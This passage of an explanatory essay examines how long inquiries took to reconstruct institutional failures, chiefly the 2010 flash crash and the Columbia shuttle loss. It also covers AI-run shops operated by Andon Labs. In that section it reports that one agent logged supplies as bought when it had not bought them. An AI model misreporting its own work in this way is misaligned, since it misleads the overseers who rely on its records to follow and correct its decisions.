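# How long public inquiries took to reconstruct major institutional failures

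## What an inquiry reconstructs and how its time is counted

A public inquiry is an official investigation into a disaster or a failure of government. One practical question is how long outsiders must wait before they can say what the institution decided and why. A newer question is whether that wait would be relevant to an organization run by AI systems. According to *Public inquiries*, from the London think tank Institute for Government, completed British inquiries since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, with a range from 45 days to more than thirteen years.

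Most of the evidence here comes from four inquiries. Staff of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported jointly on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The US Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The Iraq Inquiry examined British policy before, during and after the 2003 invasion.

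### Events, causes and reasons

Reconstruction means establishing afterwards, from records and witnesses, what an organization did, what caused the outcome and why its people or systems decided as they did. The Iraq Inquiry's chairman described its work similarly in *Sir John Chilcot's opening statement* (Chilcot, 2009), saying that his committee was piecing events together from documents and from people who had been there.

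That definition contains three jobs, and official descriptions tend to combine two of them. Jason Beer KC, a leading British authority on inquiries cited by the Institute for Government, says an inquiry has three questions to answer: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to prevent a repeat. Recommendations deal with prevention. "Why it happened" covers both the part that broke and the manager who chose to leave it in place, and the evidence for each comes from different sources and at different speeds.

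Suppose a town's tap water makes several hundred people ill one Monday. The treatment works keeps automatic logs, so by Wednesday investigators have the sequence of events: the chlorine pump stopped at 2.10 a.m., an alarm sounded fifteen minutes later and an operator silenced it. A laboratory takes another three weeks to find the cause, a corroded sensor that had been reading too high and had led the control program to shut off the chlorine. It then takes eight months of budget papers, e-mails and interviews to establish why the company had twice put off replacing the sensor and why the operator rang no one. This stage is slow partly because two of the managers have left and a third remembers the crucial meeting differently from the minutes.

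The jobs don't have to finish in that order. If the company had kept a signed memo explaining the postponement, investigators might have understood the reasons within a week, while the laboratory was still working on the sensor.

The Columbia inquiry followed roughly the same pattern as the waterworks. According to *Report Says NASA Culture Played Major Role in Columbia Accident* (2003), a news report from the day after the board published, officials had determined months earlier that a piece of insulating foam had struck and damaged the shuttle's left wing at launch. The board kept working after that. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) has one part on the accident and another on why it occurred, including a long chapter on decision-making at NASA, and the board gave the organizational causes as much weight as the foam. The time it took to explain the loss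 of Columbia could fairly be counted to either the finding about the foam or the board's report months later.

Inquiries also do work other than reconstruction. The Columbia board evaluated the safety of the entire shuttle program while investigating the accident. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016), delivered the day the Iraq report came out, lists among his committee's questions "whether it was right and necessary to invade Iraq in March 2003", which requires judgment as well as facts. An inquiry's duration is therefore an upper limit on the time reconstruction took, and the published dates do not show how much shorter that time was.

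### Three clocks

An inquiry's time can be counted from the event to the start of the inquiry, from the start to the final report, or from the event to the final report. The third interval is the sum of the first two, which have to be measured separately to tell whether a long total means that a government hesitated or that investigators struggled. Using procedures prepared after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA had the Columbia board in place within two hours of the last signal from the spacecraft. The Iraq inquiry was launched more than six years after the invasion.

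Reconstruction latency is the general term for the time from an event, or from when someone asks about it, to an account that meets a stated standard of evidence. For a disaster, it makes sense to count from the event, since people start asking about it immediately. For routine decisions, it is usually fairer to count from the question, because nobody asks about most of them until something goes wrong.

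The start of an inquiry could be its announcement, the appointment of its chair or its first hearing, and these can be years apart. The Institute for Government notes that the British inquiry into undercover policing opened five years after it was announced in 2015, and that two others, on the Edinburgh trams and the death of Alexander Litvinenko, spent a third of their time setting up. The most comparable starting date is probably the day a body has its members and can begin work. An inquiry by a regulator's own staff hardly has a starting date, because the staff were already in place when the event happened.

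The event can be just as hard to date. The flash crash lasted part of one afternoon. The *Statement by Sir John Chilcot, Chairman of the Iraq Inquiry* (2009) sets out a remit running from the summer of 2001 to the end of July 2009. The inquiry published its report in July 2016, about fifteen years after the period began, thirteen after the invasion and seven after the period ended. All three figures are correct, and an author could make the inquiry look slow or quick by choosing among them.

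### First, full and settled accounts

The end point also needs to be defined carefully. The first account is the first published description of events, the full account is the inquiry's final report, and the settled account is the explanation that later investigation does not overturn.

The flash crash shows how far apart the first account and the full one can be. The regulators' staffs released preliminary findings twelve days after the event, according to the SEC (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the final findings to 30 September, more than four months later. At the launch of the Iraq Inquiry, Chilcot left room for an interim report but thought a single report at the end more likely. The committee's first written account was also its full one, though by then it had heard much of its evidence in public.

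The date when an account became settled can be known only in hindsight, and even then it is provisional. In the waterworks example, an engineer might show a year after the final report that the sensor was sound and that faulty wiring had produced the high readings. The date of the full account would stay the same, but the explanation people ought to believe would change. Most comparisons of inquiries, including this one, therefore rest mainly on full accounts, which have a publication date. As a result, a quick report with a wrong explanation scores better in these comparisons than a slow report with a right one.

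### Why volumes of evidence do not compare directly

Inquiries often publish how much material they handled, but dividing that figure by the number of months is a poor way to compare their speed, because the units vary. A document may be a two-line e-mail or a nine-hundred-page manual. If one inquiry counts 30,000 documents averaging one page and another counts 30,000 averaging ten, the second has ten times as much to read. A data record is one line in a machine's log, such as the entry for a single order to buy shares. Analysts write programs to sort and filter records instead of reading them one by one, so a million more records may add a few hours of computing, whereas a million more pages would take someone years to read.

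An inquiry may receive a document without reading it, or read it without citing it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that its investigators "examined" more than 30,000 documents, which could mean anything from close study to a glance at the title page. The board's further volumes separate the documents that the report cites from others that it does not. Chilcot announced that the Iraq Inquiry would have access to all the information the government held, but a right to ask for documents is little indication of how many the committee received.

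An audit trail can be far more useful than other records of the same size because it lets an investigator follow each step of a transaction or decision in time order. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule adopted two years after the flash crash, required US exchanges to plan a shared system that would track every order from its inception to its execution. With a record like that, investigators can establish the sequence of events almost at once. They may still not know the reasons for those events, because a log can show that a trader sold at 2.32 p.m. but not what the trader was thinking.

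### The kinds of body

The four inquiries had different legal bases, which affected who could ask questions and who had to answer. Employees of the two regulators, who already supervised the markets and knew them, wrote the flash crash report for the agencies' joint advisory committee. An accident board such as Columbia's is a temporary panel that an agency convenes under rules it wrote beforehand. Columbia's had thirteen members, supported by a staff and several hundred NASA engineers. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission through a statute that set its questions and powers.

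British inquiries are either statutory or non-statutory. A statutory inquiry, now usually held under the Inquiries Act 2005, can compel people to testify and hand over evidence. A non-statutory inquiry can do neither, and it cannot take evidence under oath. Ministers can convert a non-statutory inquiry into a statutory one partway through, as they did with the inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system. The Iraq Inquiry was a non-statutory committee of Privy Counsellors (senior figures whom the monarch formally appoints as advisers), so it could not compel witnesses. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, said it "may ask any British citizen to appear before it".

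The Institute for Government found that statutory inquiries, which have powers of compulsion, have on average taken twice as long as non-statutory ones. The legal scholar Ireton (2025), in *Forensic, Policy, and Truth-Telling Inquiries and UK Public Inquiry Reform*, draws on research by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, to argue that time and cost depend more on an inquiry's subject, scope and approach than on its legal status. She adds that statutory inquiries often don't use their powers, because having them is enough to bring in reluctant witnesses. The two findings are consistent if ministers tend to choose statutory inquiries for subjects that are already large and contentious, in which case the difference in length mostly reflects the subjects.

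Ireton's distinction between three kinds of inquiry may explain duration better. Forensic inquiries examine a disaster or scandal in detail and give a view on culpability, policy inquiries look at broad failings to shape future rules, and truth-telling inquiries record the testimony of those harmed. In her account, detailed forensic work may take longer. Most inquiries mix the three. The Iraq Inquiry did some forensic and some policy work, since its task was to establish what happened over eight years and to draw lessons for future governments.

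### Organizations run by AI systems

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions while people set the aims and review the results. Its human principals are the people it acts for and should take direction from, such as owners, ministers or boards.

Andon Labs runs some small examples, which its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls "autonomous organizations". It started with vending machines and has since added shops and cafés. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 to spend, a company card, internet access and instructions to turn a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. *Anthropic's office launched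 an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that other Andon businesses divide the work, with a lead agent in charge of sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages.

Lichtenberg reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told an editor at *Fortune* that these businesses have no human decision-makers. The episode in Stan's headline suggests a little more human involvement. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and over the following months it gave warnings and extra training to a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually, people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

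An organization drifts when its decisions move away from what its human principals want, without their having chosen it. The attendance affair is a mild and slightly awkward example, because the forgotten rule was Luna's, not the owners', so the owners' wishes may not have been at stake. Still, Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, and no one at the lab had decided on months of leniency. The affair was easy to explain afterwards because there were conversation logs and only one worker to ask about.

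A larger organization would be harder to follow, partly because of its decision tempo, the number of consequential decisions it makes per day. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the name of the shop's agent, Luna, puts the shop's figure at "dozens of decisions daily", most of them made without human input. That is the agent's own count, and it includes some decisions that few people would call consequential. A commenter had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's, but the post gave a description instead. Even when an agent keeps records, they can be wrong. Lichtenberg reports that another Andon agent, swamped with requests while buying supplies for a conference, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them.

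Multiplying decision tempo by reconstruction latency gives latency in decisions, the number of further decisions an organization makes before anyone has explained a given one. An organization that makes forty decisions a day and needs ten days to explain one will have made four hundred more by the time the explanation arrives. The conjecture is that growth in this number could be a warning sign that human direction of the organization is slipping.

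## The 2010 flash crash: five months

US share prices had been drifting down all day on 6 May 2010, amid worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2.40 p.m. the main indices dropped about another 5% in five minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The SEC counted over 300 individual stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) that fell by more than 60%, and some that had stood at $30 or more sold for a penny or less. As Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016), shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2.46 p.m. to one cent at 2.49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

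In a statement the same day, the SEC (2010) and the CFTC undertook to review the trading and publish what they found. The main dates after that were:

| Date | Step | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | Staffs publish preliminary findings | 12 |
| Early July 2010 | CFTC staff finish analysing the futures market | about 60 |
| Mid-August 2010 | SEC staff have the share data in one database and end their interviews | about 100 |
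| 30 September 2010 | Date of the final staff report, released a day later | 147 |
| 18 February 2011 | Joint advisory committee publishes recommendations | 288 |

The CFTC and SEC staffs quickly published a first account, the 151-page *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They set out six working hypotheses and warned that further data might substantially alter their findings. They had seen no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but would not rule any of them out. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, later said that the preliminary report contained facts and lines of inquiry "but no real explanations". His speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), is the fullest description of how the staffs worked.

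Within the first fortnight, the staffs knew about the trade that would be at the centre of the final report. A single trader, whom the law generally barred them from discussing further, had sold stock-index futures from 2.32 to 2.51 p.m. and accounted for about 9% of trading in those minutes. Berman thought it would have been premature to blame the trade based on prices and volumes alone, because the trader sold half of the contracts after 2.45 p.m., when the price was already recovering. The staffs spent the next nineteen weeks working out whether the trade was a cause of the crash.

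### Why the staffs needed order books

An order book is the list of offers to buy and sell waiting on an exchange at each price. Suppose buyers of a stock are waiting to take 300 shares at $30.00, 500 at $29.95 and 1,000 at $29.80, and the only other bid is at one cent. Someone then sends an order to sell 2,000 shares at whatever price is available. The first 1,800 go to the three groups of buyers, and the last 200 sell for a cent each. Traders call a bid like the one-cent bid a stub quote, which a dealer who has to keep a price posted enters without expecting to trade.

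The list of completed trades shows the price falling from $29.80 to a cent, but not the reason. The order book would show that the buyers had run out, but ordinary market data don't include it. According to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), the public feed of US share trading carries trades and the best bid and offer on each exchange, without any of the orders queued behind them.

Many traders suspected from the start that buyers had disappeared on 6 May. To test this, the SEC's economists needed to know how many orders had been waiting at every price in thousands of stocks before, during and after the fall. They also needed to know whether buyers had disappeared first from the share markets or the futures market, since that would indicate where the trouble began.

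### One futures market and many share markets

The futures trading was the easier half to reconstruct. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and investors use it to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so the CFTC had all the relevant data within a few weeks. By early July, its staff had finished a detailed study of the full order book.

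The investigators found that buy orders for the E-Mini had been dwindling for most of the day. According to Berman, bids for about 100,000 contracts were waiting in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, about 15,000 at 2.40 p.m. and about 1,000 some four minutes later. For most of the day, the decline was in bids further from the current price. Bids very close to it stayed steady, so a trader who watched only those would have seen nothing wrong.

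Share trading was much harder to reconstruct because US stocks trade on many exchanges at once, and also off exchanges through brokers and private venues. The SEC described the steps it took in the 2012 rule that created the consolidated audit trail.

Staff first asked for order books from the exchanges that sold them or could easily compile them, which left part of the market uncovered. They tried to fill the gap with the audit trails that brokers and exchanges already kept. Staff could link these well enough to show the trading in one stock over one period, but could not rebuild the books from them because they could not identify and remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence.

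Both faults would have distorted the findings. If a broker receives an order for 1,000 shares and passes it to an exchange, the order may appear in both firms' records. Without a shared identifier, an analyst may count 2,000 shares of demand. Clock differences mattered because the inquiry had to establish which events came first. If one exchange's clock runs two seconds ahead of another's, a wave of cancelled bids can seem to come before the price fall that caused it.

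The staff therefore gave up on joining the audit trails and instead merged the order books of the four exchanges that could supply them: Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange, its sister exchange Arca, and BATS. The merged set had more than 5.3 billion records, and testing even a small change to the merging method took significant computer time. Berman said that a dedicated team spent three months on this problem alone. Data providers had told the SEC that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, so the staff generally worked minute by minute, which was enough to follow the supply of buyers.

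The SEC says it took nearly five months to get an accurate picture of the share order books, and even then the picture covered only an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders. That was enough to establish that buyers had disappeared first from the E-Mini and then from the share markets.

The two halves of the inquiry are useful to compare because both agencies were studying the same event to the same deadline, using specialists in their own markets. The SEC's job would have been bigger even with perfect records, because it was studying thousands of stocks and the CFTC only one contract. But Berman's description suggests that fragmented records caused most of the gap of nearly three months, since he attributes the delay to every exchange having its own formats, conventions and databases.

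The CFTC's finished analysis could not explain the crash by itself, because the explanation also depended on the SEC's records. Investigators had to wait about twelve weeks for the SEC to catch up before they could tell whether the futures market had led or followed the stock market.

### Asking the traders

An order book can show when buyers left but not why, so the SEC also interviewed people while it worked on the data. From June to mid-August, teams of 20 or more staff from several divisions held long interviews with market makers (firms that routinely offer both to buy and to sell), high-frequency traders, brokers, asset managers and the exchanges. They asked each firm how it normally traded and then had it go through what it did on the afternoon of 6 May.

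Berman said the staff expected to hear a lot from trading firms about two exchange mechanisms discussed in the preliminary report. The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in a stock when its price moves sharply. Under a separate rule called self-help, an exchange may stop sending orders to another exchange that keeps responding too slowly. The firms generally said neither had much affected their trading. They said they had pulled back because they were reaching their own risk limits and couldn't tell whether the prices on their systems were real. They could not trade on wrong data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

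It is unclear how many people worked on the reconstruction. Neither Berman nor the SEC's 2012 account gave a total for staff or interviews, and the CFTC's staff would be in addition to the SEC's. Berman said the SEC held three or four interviews a day at the peak. Four every working day from the start of June to mid-August would come to a little over 200, so the real number of interviews was probably well below that.

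The interviews ended at about the time the share database was ready, so establishing the reasons took no longer than establishing the facts. Work on the data held up the inquiry. Jim Burns, then deputy director of the SEC's trading division, said in Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012) that most of the time between the two reports was "data and number crunching". The interviews probably went faster because the witnesses were professionals describing a single afternoon a few months earlier, many worked for firms that the SEC regulated, and most had little reason to fear that the findings would ruin them.

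Regulators also acted before they had an explanation. Within weeks the exchanges were adopting a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. By October the rule had paused trading in about a dozen stocks, and it also covered the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds. Such a rule can limit the damage from a crash whatever its cause.

### The large sell order

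The full account starts with a fund manager that set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against falling prices. It used a program that, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

With a rule like that, a program can drive up its own selling rate even when no new buyers appear. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it sells 3,600.

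The crash seems to have unfolded roughly as follows. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, were among the first to buy. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then aggressively sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. Arbitrageurs also bought the futures, which had become cheaper, and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Berman said the selling program finished its order much faster than anyone might have anticipated, and that long-term buyers couldn't keep up. At 2.45.28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price rebounded.

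Berman reported that 17 high-frequency trading firms made up between 40% and 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, roughly their usual level. They took about as much liquidity (the supply of waiting buyers and sellers) as they provided. In his view, they did not directly cause the wave of selling, but they joined it.

The regulators identified the seller only as a "large fundamental investor", but the press had already named it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said in May that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010).

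The report drew objections almost at once. In a reply quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the Chicago Mercantile Exchange called the sale a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and said prices had clearly been under pressure before the order arrived. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that five months of work had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

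Berman replied that critics were looking for the wrong kind of effect. The order's individual sales did not line up with each price move, and he said the inquiry would have been much easier if they had. The CFTC had found that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this change took a few minutes to spread. This is a reasonable reply to the 1.3% figure, since the day's total includes hours when the order did not exist. It also makes the claim harder to test, because an investigator cannot point to a single trade as evidence of a cause that works through other people's reactions.

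### Navinder Sarao and the later tests

In 2015, about five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The government alleged that he had kept large sell orders for the E-Mini in the order book at prices too far from the market for anyone to accept, and that this had contributed materially to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not settle how much his orders contributed to the crash.

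Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation with the exchange's records of the E-Mini order book, which covered ten price levels on each side and timed every event to the millisecond. They also used Nasdaq's record of orders for the largest fund tracking the S&P 500. They found the pattern the government described in the hour before the crash, with offers to sell outweighing bids to buy by a growing margin, but only at prices well away from the market. Over several days of trading, however, they found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and later price movements.

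"The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction" concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it even if they had. Its data fitted the 2010 explanation that a big sale, carried out in a disruptive way, hit a nervous market. In the paper's simulation, that combination also produces a flash crash.

This supports the 2010 account, but with limits that the three researchers acknowledge. Their simulation is only one possible explanation. Nobody outside the trading firms has the programs that were running that day, so nobody can rerun the afternoon with Sarao's orders or the big sale removed. If some of those programs were reacting to orders deep in the book, his orders might have mattered after all, and the researchers accept that they cannot disprove this.

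Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some trades in the fund reached the public feed with growing delays, which began at about the time the crash did. When the lag reached 90 seconds, the system started to label those reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because the prices they saw were stale, or the reports may have fallen behind because trading was so heavy. They called their evidence on this preliminary.

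The account of the flash crash is only partly settled. The order of events has held up well, and Aldrich and colleagues also treat the futures market as the epicentre. How much weight to give the sell order is still a matter of judgment, and some journalists have since treated Sarao's role as established. In early 2021, The Nation Thailand's *GameStop frenzy leaves mess for Wall Street regulators* described a London trader as having "helped trigger" the crash but did not mention the sale.

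The CFTC had the whole E-Mini order book by July 2010, and Sarao's orders must have been in it. Yet according to Aldrich and colleagues, the 2010 staff reports did not accurately show the imbalances that the government later attributed to him. Complete records made the first explanation quicker, but finding a second possible cause depended on someone thinking to look for it.

### MIDAS and the consolidated audit trail

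At the time of the crash, the SEC had no computer system for watching the whole market, though Berman told Markets Media in 2012 that most people had pictured it with one. The SEC then bought a system, now called MIDAS, that collects the detailed order feeds that exchanges sell to professional traders. MIDAS takes in about a billion records a day from 13 exchanges, timestamped to the microsecond, and lets staff analyse 100 billion at a time. It can quickly rebuild a stock's order book for a chosen period, roughly the task that took a team three months in 2010.

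MIDAS does not identify who placed an order, and Berman said that it would not cover private trading venues. The consolidated audit trail was meant to fill those gaps by tying each order to a customer and covering brokers as well as exchanges. The SEC had largely drafted the proposal before the crash and published it a few weeks afterwards. In its 2012 rule, the SEC said that such a trail would probably have let regulators do the 2010 analysis much more quickly. Berman had claimed in his speech that with the trail he could have given the speech "a few months ago". Both were arguing for the SEC's own project, but the claim is plausible for the work of merging share data. The trail would not have helped with futures, because it covers only stocks and options.

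Regulators waited about ten years for the consolidated audit trail, a system of trading records that would have let them reconstruct the crash in less than five months. The SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the system, in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. Trading data began to flow in 2020, according to *Government in the Dark* by SIFMA, a securities industry association that is critical of the system.

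The audit trail's projected running cost also grew, from $55 million a year in 2016 to more than $248 million by November 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Orders Operating Cost Cuts to CAT* (2025). Building it had cost more than $500 million. In July 2025 a federal court struck down its funding arrangement after a lawsuit by the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group, but delayed the effect of the ruling. That September the SEC ordered savings, expected to be $50 million to $70 million a year against the 2025 budget, according to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*. The SEC approved a new funding model in March 2026 and at about the same time had data more than three years old deleted from the trail.

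Deleting old data makes later reconstruction harder. The government charged Sarao about five years after the crash. If a similar suspicion about share trading took that long to surface now, the audit trail would no longer hold the evidence, and investigators would have to rely on whatever records individual firms had kept.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the commission would run the trail itself with money from Congress, and that exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data as they do now. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Under the proposal most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Two of these firms' clocks could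 still differ by up to a tenth of a second, so putting events in sequence would be much easier than it was, but still difficult at times.

### Later market events

Two later episodes offer a rough check on whether better data led to quicker explanations. On 15 October 2014, yields on US government bonds plunged and recovered within minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators published a joint staff report in July 2015, about nine months later. MIDAS was running by then, but it collects data on stocks, options and futures, and much government bond trading happens outside those markets.

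In January 2021 small investors, many of them following discussions on Reddit, drove up the price of the video-game retailer GameStop. The number of accounts trading the stock reached 900,000 on 27 January, according to Reuters (Price, 2021). The SEC's staff published their report 264 days later, on 18 October, whereas the flash crash report had taken 147 days.

This doesn't mean that the new records failed. GameStop's rise lasted for weeks, and the staff had no single sudden fall to explain. They also discussed how trades are settled and how apps encourage people to trade, among other subjects, as Gensler (2021), then the SEC's chairman, said when he presented the report. The audit trail was still far from finished. The published dates don't show how long the data work took, so they can't show whether the trail shortened it.

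*An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) objected that SEC staff had used account numbers from the audit trail to stand for customers, although one customer can have several accounts and one account can have several customers. The staff's data also began on 24 December 2020, so they could not see what anyone had bought before then.

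## The loss of the shuttle Columbia: seven months

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing its seven astronauts. The accident board published its report on 26 August, 206 days later. NASA staff had known since the day after launch that a piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing. The board therefore had to explain both what destroyed the spacecraft and why NASA had taken no pictures of the wing while the crew were in orbit.

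| Date (2003) | Step | Days after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | NASA activates the investigation board | 0 |
| 19 March | Searchers find the on-board data recorder | 46 |
| 6 May | Board publishes a second-by-second timeline of the re-entry | 94 |
| 6 June | Foam fired at a wing panel cracks it | 125 |
| 7 July | Foam fired at a second panel knocks a hole in it | 156 |
| 26 August | Board publishes its report | 206 |
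| October | Supporting volumes appear | over 240 |

### A board within two hours

Mission Control lost contact with Columbia at 8.59 a.m. Eastern time. About thirteen minutes later, a controller took a mobile phone call from someone who had seen the break-up on television, and the flight director ordered the doors locked. Staff then archived the mission data at their consoles. Officials put the launch pad under guard and impounded hardware, software and data at NASA and contractor sites. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, activated the board at 10.30 a.m. and named Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as its chairman.

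All of this followed the plan NASA made after Challenger. Because of the plan, nobody had to argue about whether to hold an inquiry or who should run it, and records were preserved in the first hours, when they are easiest to lose or alter. The flash crash investigators had no such plan for collecting share data.

The plan's weakness was that NASA chose its own investigators. *Columbia Timeline* (Banke, 2003) records that, under pressure from Democrats in Congress, O'Keefe said on 6 February that he would revise the board's charter to add outsiders. On 5 March the board asked him for three more members: the physicist Douglas Osheroff, the former astronaut Sally Ride and the space policy scholar John Logsdon. Scott Hubbard was the only NASA official among the final board's 13 members. The board was already investigating during the dispute about its independence, so the dispute didn't delay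 the work.

### People, paper and money

More than 120 staff and about 400 NASA engineers supported the board, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* (2003). Investigators examined more than 30,000 documents, held over 200 formal interviews, heard from dozens of expert witnesses and reviewed more than 3,000 submissions from the public.

The search for debris was a much larger operation than the board's investigation. More than 25,000 people from 270 organizations spent over 1.5 million hours on the search, or about 750 years of full-time work. The board's staff of 120 would have put in about 70 years if they had all worked full time for seven months. Two men died when a search helicopter crashed.

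The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which directed the search, spent more than $305 million on it. That figure excludes NASA's spending on aircraft and the wages of hundreds of civil servants. Congress separately provided $50 million for the investigation on 20 February. Banke calls this a down payment, so it isn't a measure of the inquiry's final cost.

Only part of the search's cost belongs to the inquiry, because searchers were also looking for the astronauts' remains and clearing toxic fuel tanks from fields and woods. But the search produced much of the physical evidence, and the inquiry would have cost far more if it had paid to collect that evidence itself.

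### Locating the hole in the wing

Ron Dittemore, who managed the shuttle program, told reporters on 3 February that foam was the likely root cause. Three days later he said the explanation didn't make sense to NASA. As with the flash crash, investigators had the eventual explanation within days and then spent months checking whether it was right.

Dittemore's doubt was understandable, because the piece weighed less than two pounds and most people at NASA thought foam could not seriously damage the front edge of a wing. The board explained that the shuttle ran into the foam. Both were travelling at about 1,570 miles per hour when the piece came off the external fuel tank. The foam was so light that air resistance slowed it to about 1,020 miles per hour in less than a fifth of a second, and the wing hit it at a relative speed of about 545 miles per hour.

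Two cameras, 17 and 26 miles away, had recorded the strike. Their pictures were too coarse to show damage, but analysts could trace the foam's path to an area of less than 20 square feet. The area covered part of the wing's front edge, which was made of 22 numbered panels of heat-resistant carbon material. The foam had struck somewhere between panels 6 and 9.

The debris narrowed this down further. Searchers walked in lines ten feet apart, which gave them a 75% chance of spotting an object six inches square. They recovered about 84,000 pieces, which made up 38% of the shuttle's dry weight. Technicians at the Kennedy Space Center laid the pieces out on a hangar floor in roughly their original positions and reconstructed the front edge of the left wing in three dimensions.

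Much of the debris had burned both before and after the break-up, so engineers had to work out the order of damage piece by piece. The most useful clue was the slag, the melted metal and insulation that had solidified on the panels. On most panels the materials were jumbled, as if they had all melted at once when the shuttle came apart. On panel 8 the slag lay in layers. The lowest contained insulation and metal from the fittings just behind the panel, but no aluminium, the metal used for the wing's main structure. Hot air had therefore been melting the parts behind panel 8 before it reached the rest of the wing.

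Investigators were lucky to have the recorder. Columbia was the first shuttle to fly in orbit, and it still carried extra test sensors that engineers no longer repaired. Of the 181 sensors in its wings, 55 had failed or become unreliable before the last launch. The recorder was not built to survive a crash, but searchers found it in near-perfect condition. Its 9,400 feet of tape held readings, never sent to the ground, from about 800 sensors.

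Investigators used the tape to trace the damage through the wing from the order in which wires failed. The sensor cables ran in five bundles along the back of the spar, the aluminium beam just behind the panels. Nearly all the sensors on the upper four bundles failed between 487 and 497 seconds into re-entry, while one on the lowest bundle lasted until 522 seconds. The board concluded that hot air had burned through the upper part of the spar first and then spread downwards. Mission Control saw its first odd reading at 613 seconds, when the wing could no longer be saved.

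One of the same sensors had also warmed abnormally during launch, which suggested that the hole formed then rather than in orbit.

By 6 May the board could publish a second-by-second timeline of the re-entry. Investigators from the board and NASA also wrote a joint working scenario, a single account of the accident that each new finding could confirm or contradict. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis* (2003) describes five lines of analysis that independently reached the same conclusion:

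| Evidence | What investigators found | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Launch film | Path of the foam | Panels 6 to 9 |
| Sensor timeline | Order in which the wires burned | Front panels outboard of panel 6 |
| Debris | Layered slag, erosion, scatter on the ground | Panel 8 |
| Heat calculations | A ten-inch hole would produce the recorded temperatures | Panel 8 assumed |
| Aerodynamics | Growing drag on the left wing | Damage around panel 9 |

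The five lines of evidence were not equally independent. The engineers who did the heat calculations assumed a hole in panel 8 and checked whether the temperatures would fit, so their result could support that location but could not have identified it. The film, the wiring and the slag are stronger evidence because they came from different instruments and objects, so an error in one would not have produced the same error in the others.

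The Air Force reviewed 3,180 radar and optical observations of the flight and found a small object that had been in orbit with Columbia from the second day. Analysts tested 31 materials from the shuttle's exterior and payload bay, and only a fragment of a wing panel matched the object. The board did not positively identify it.

### Firing foam at a wing

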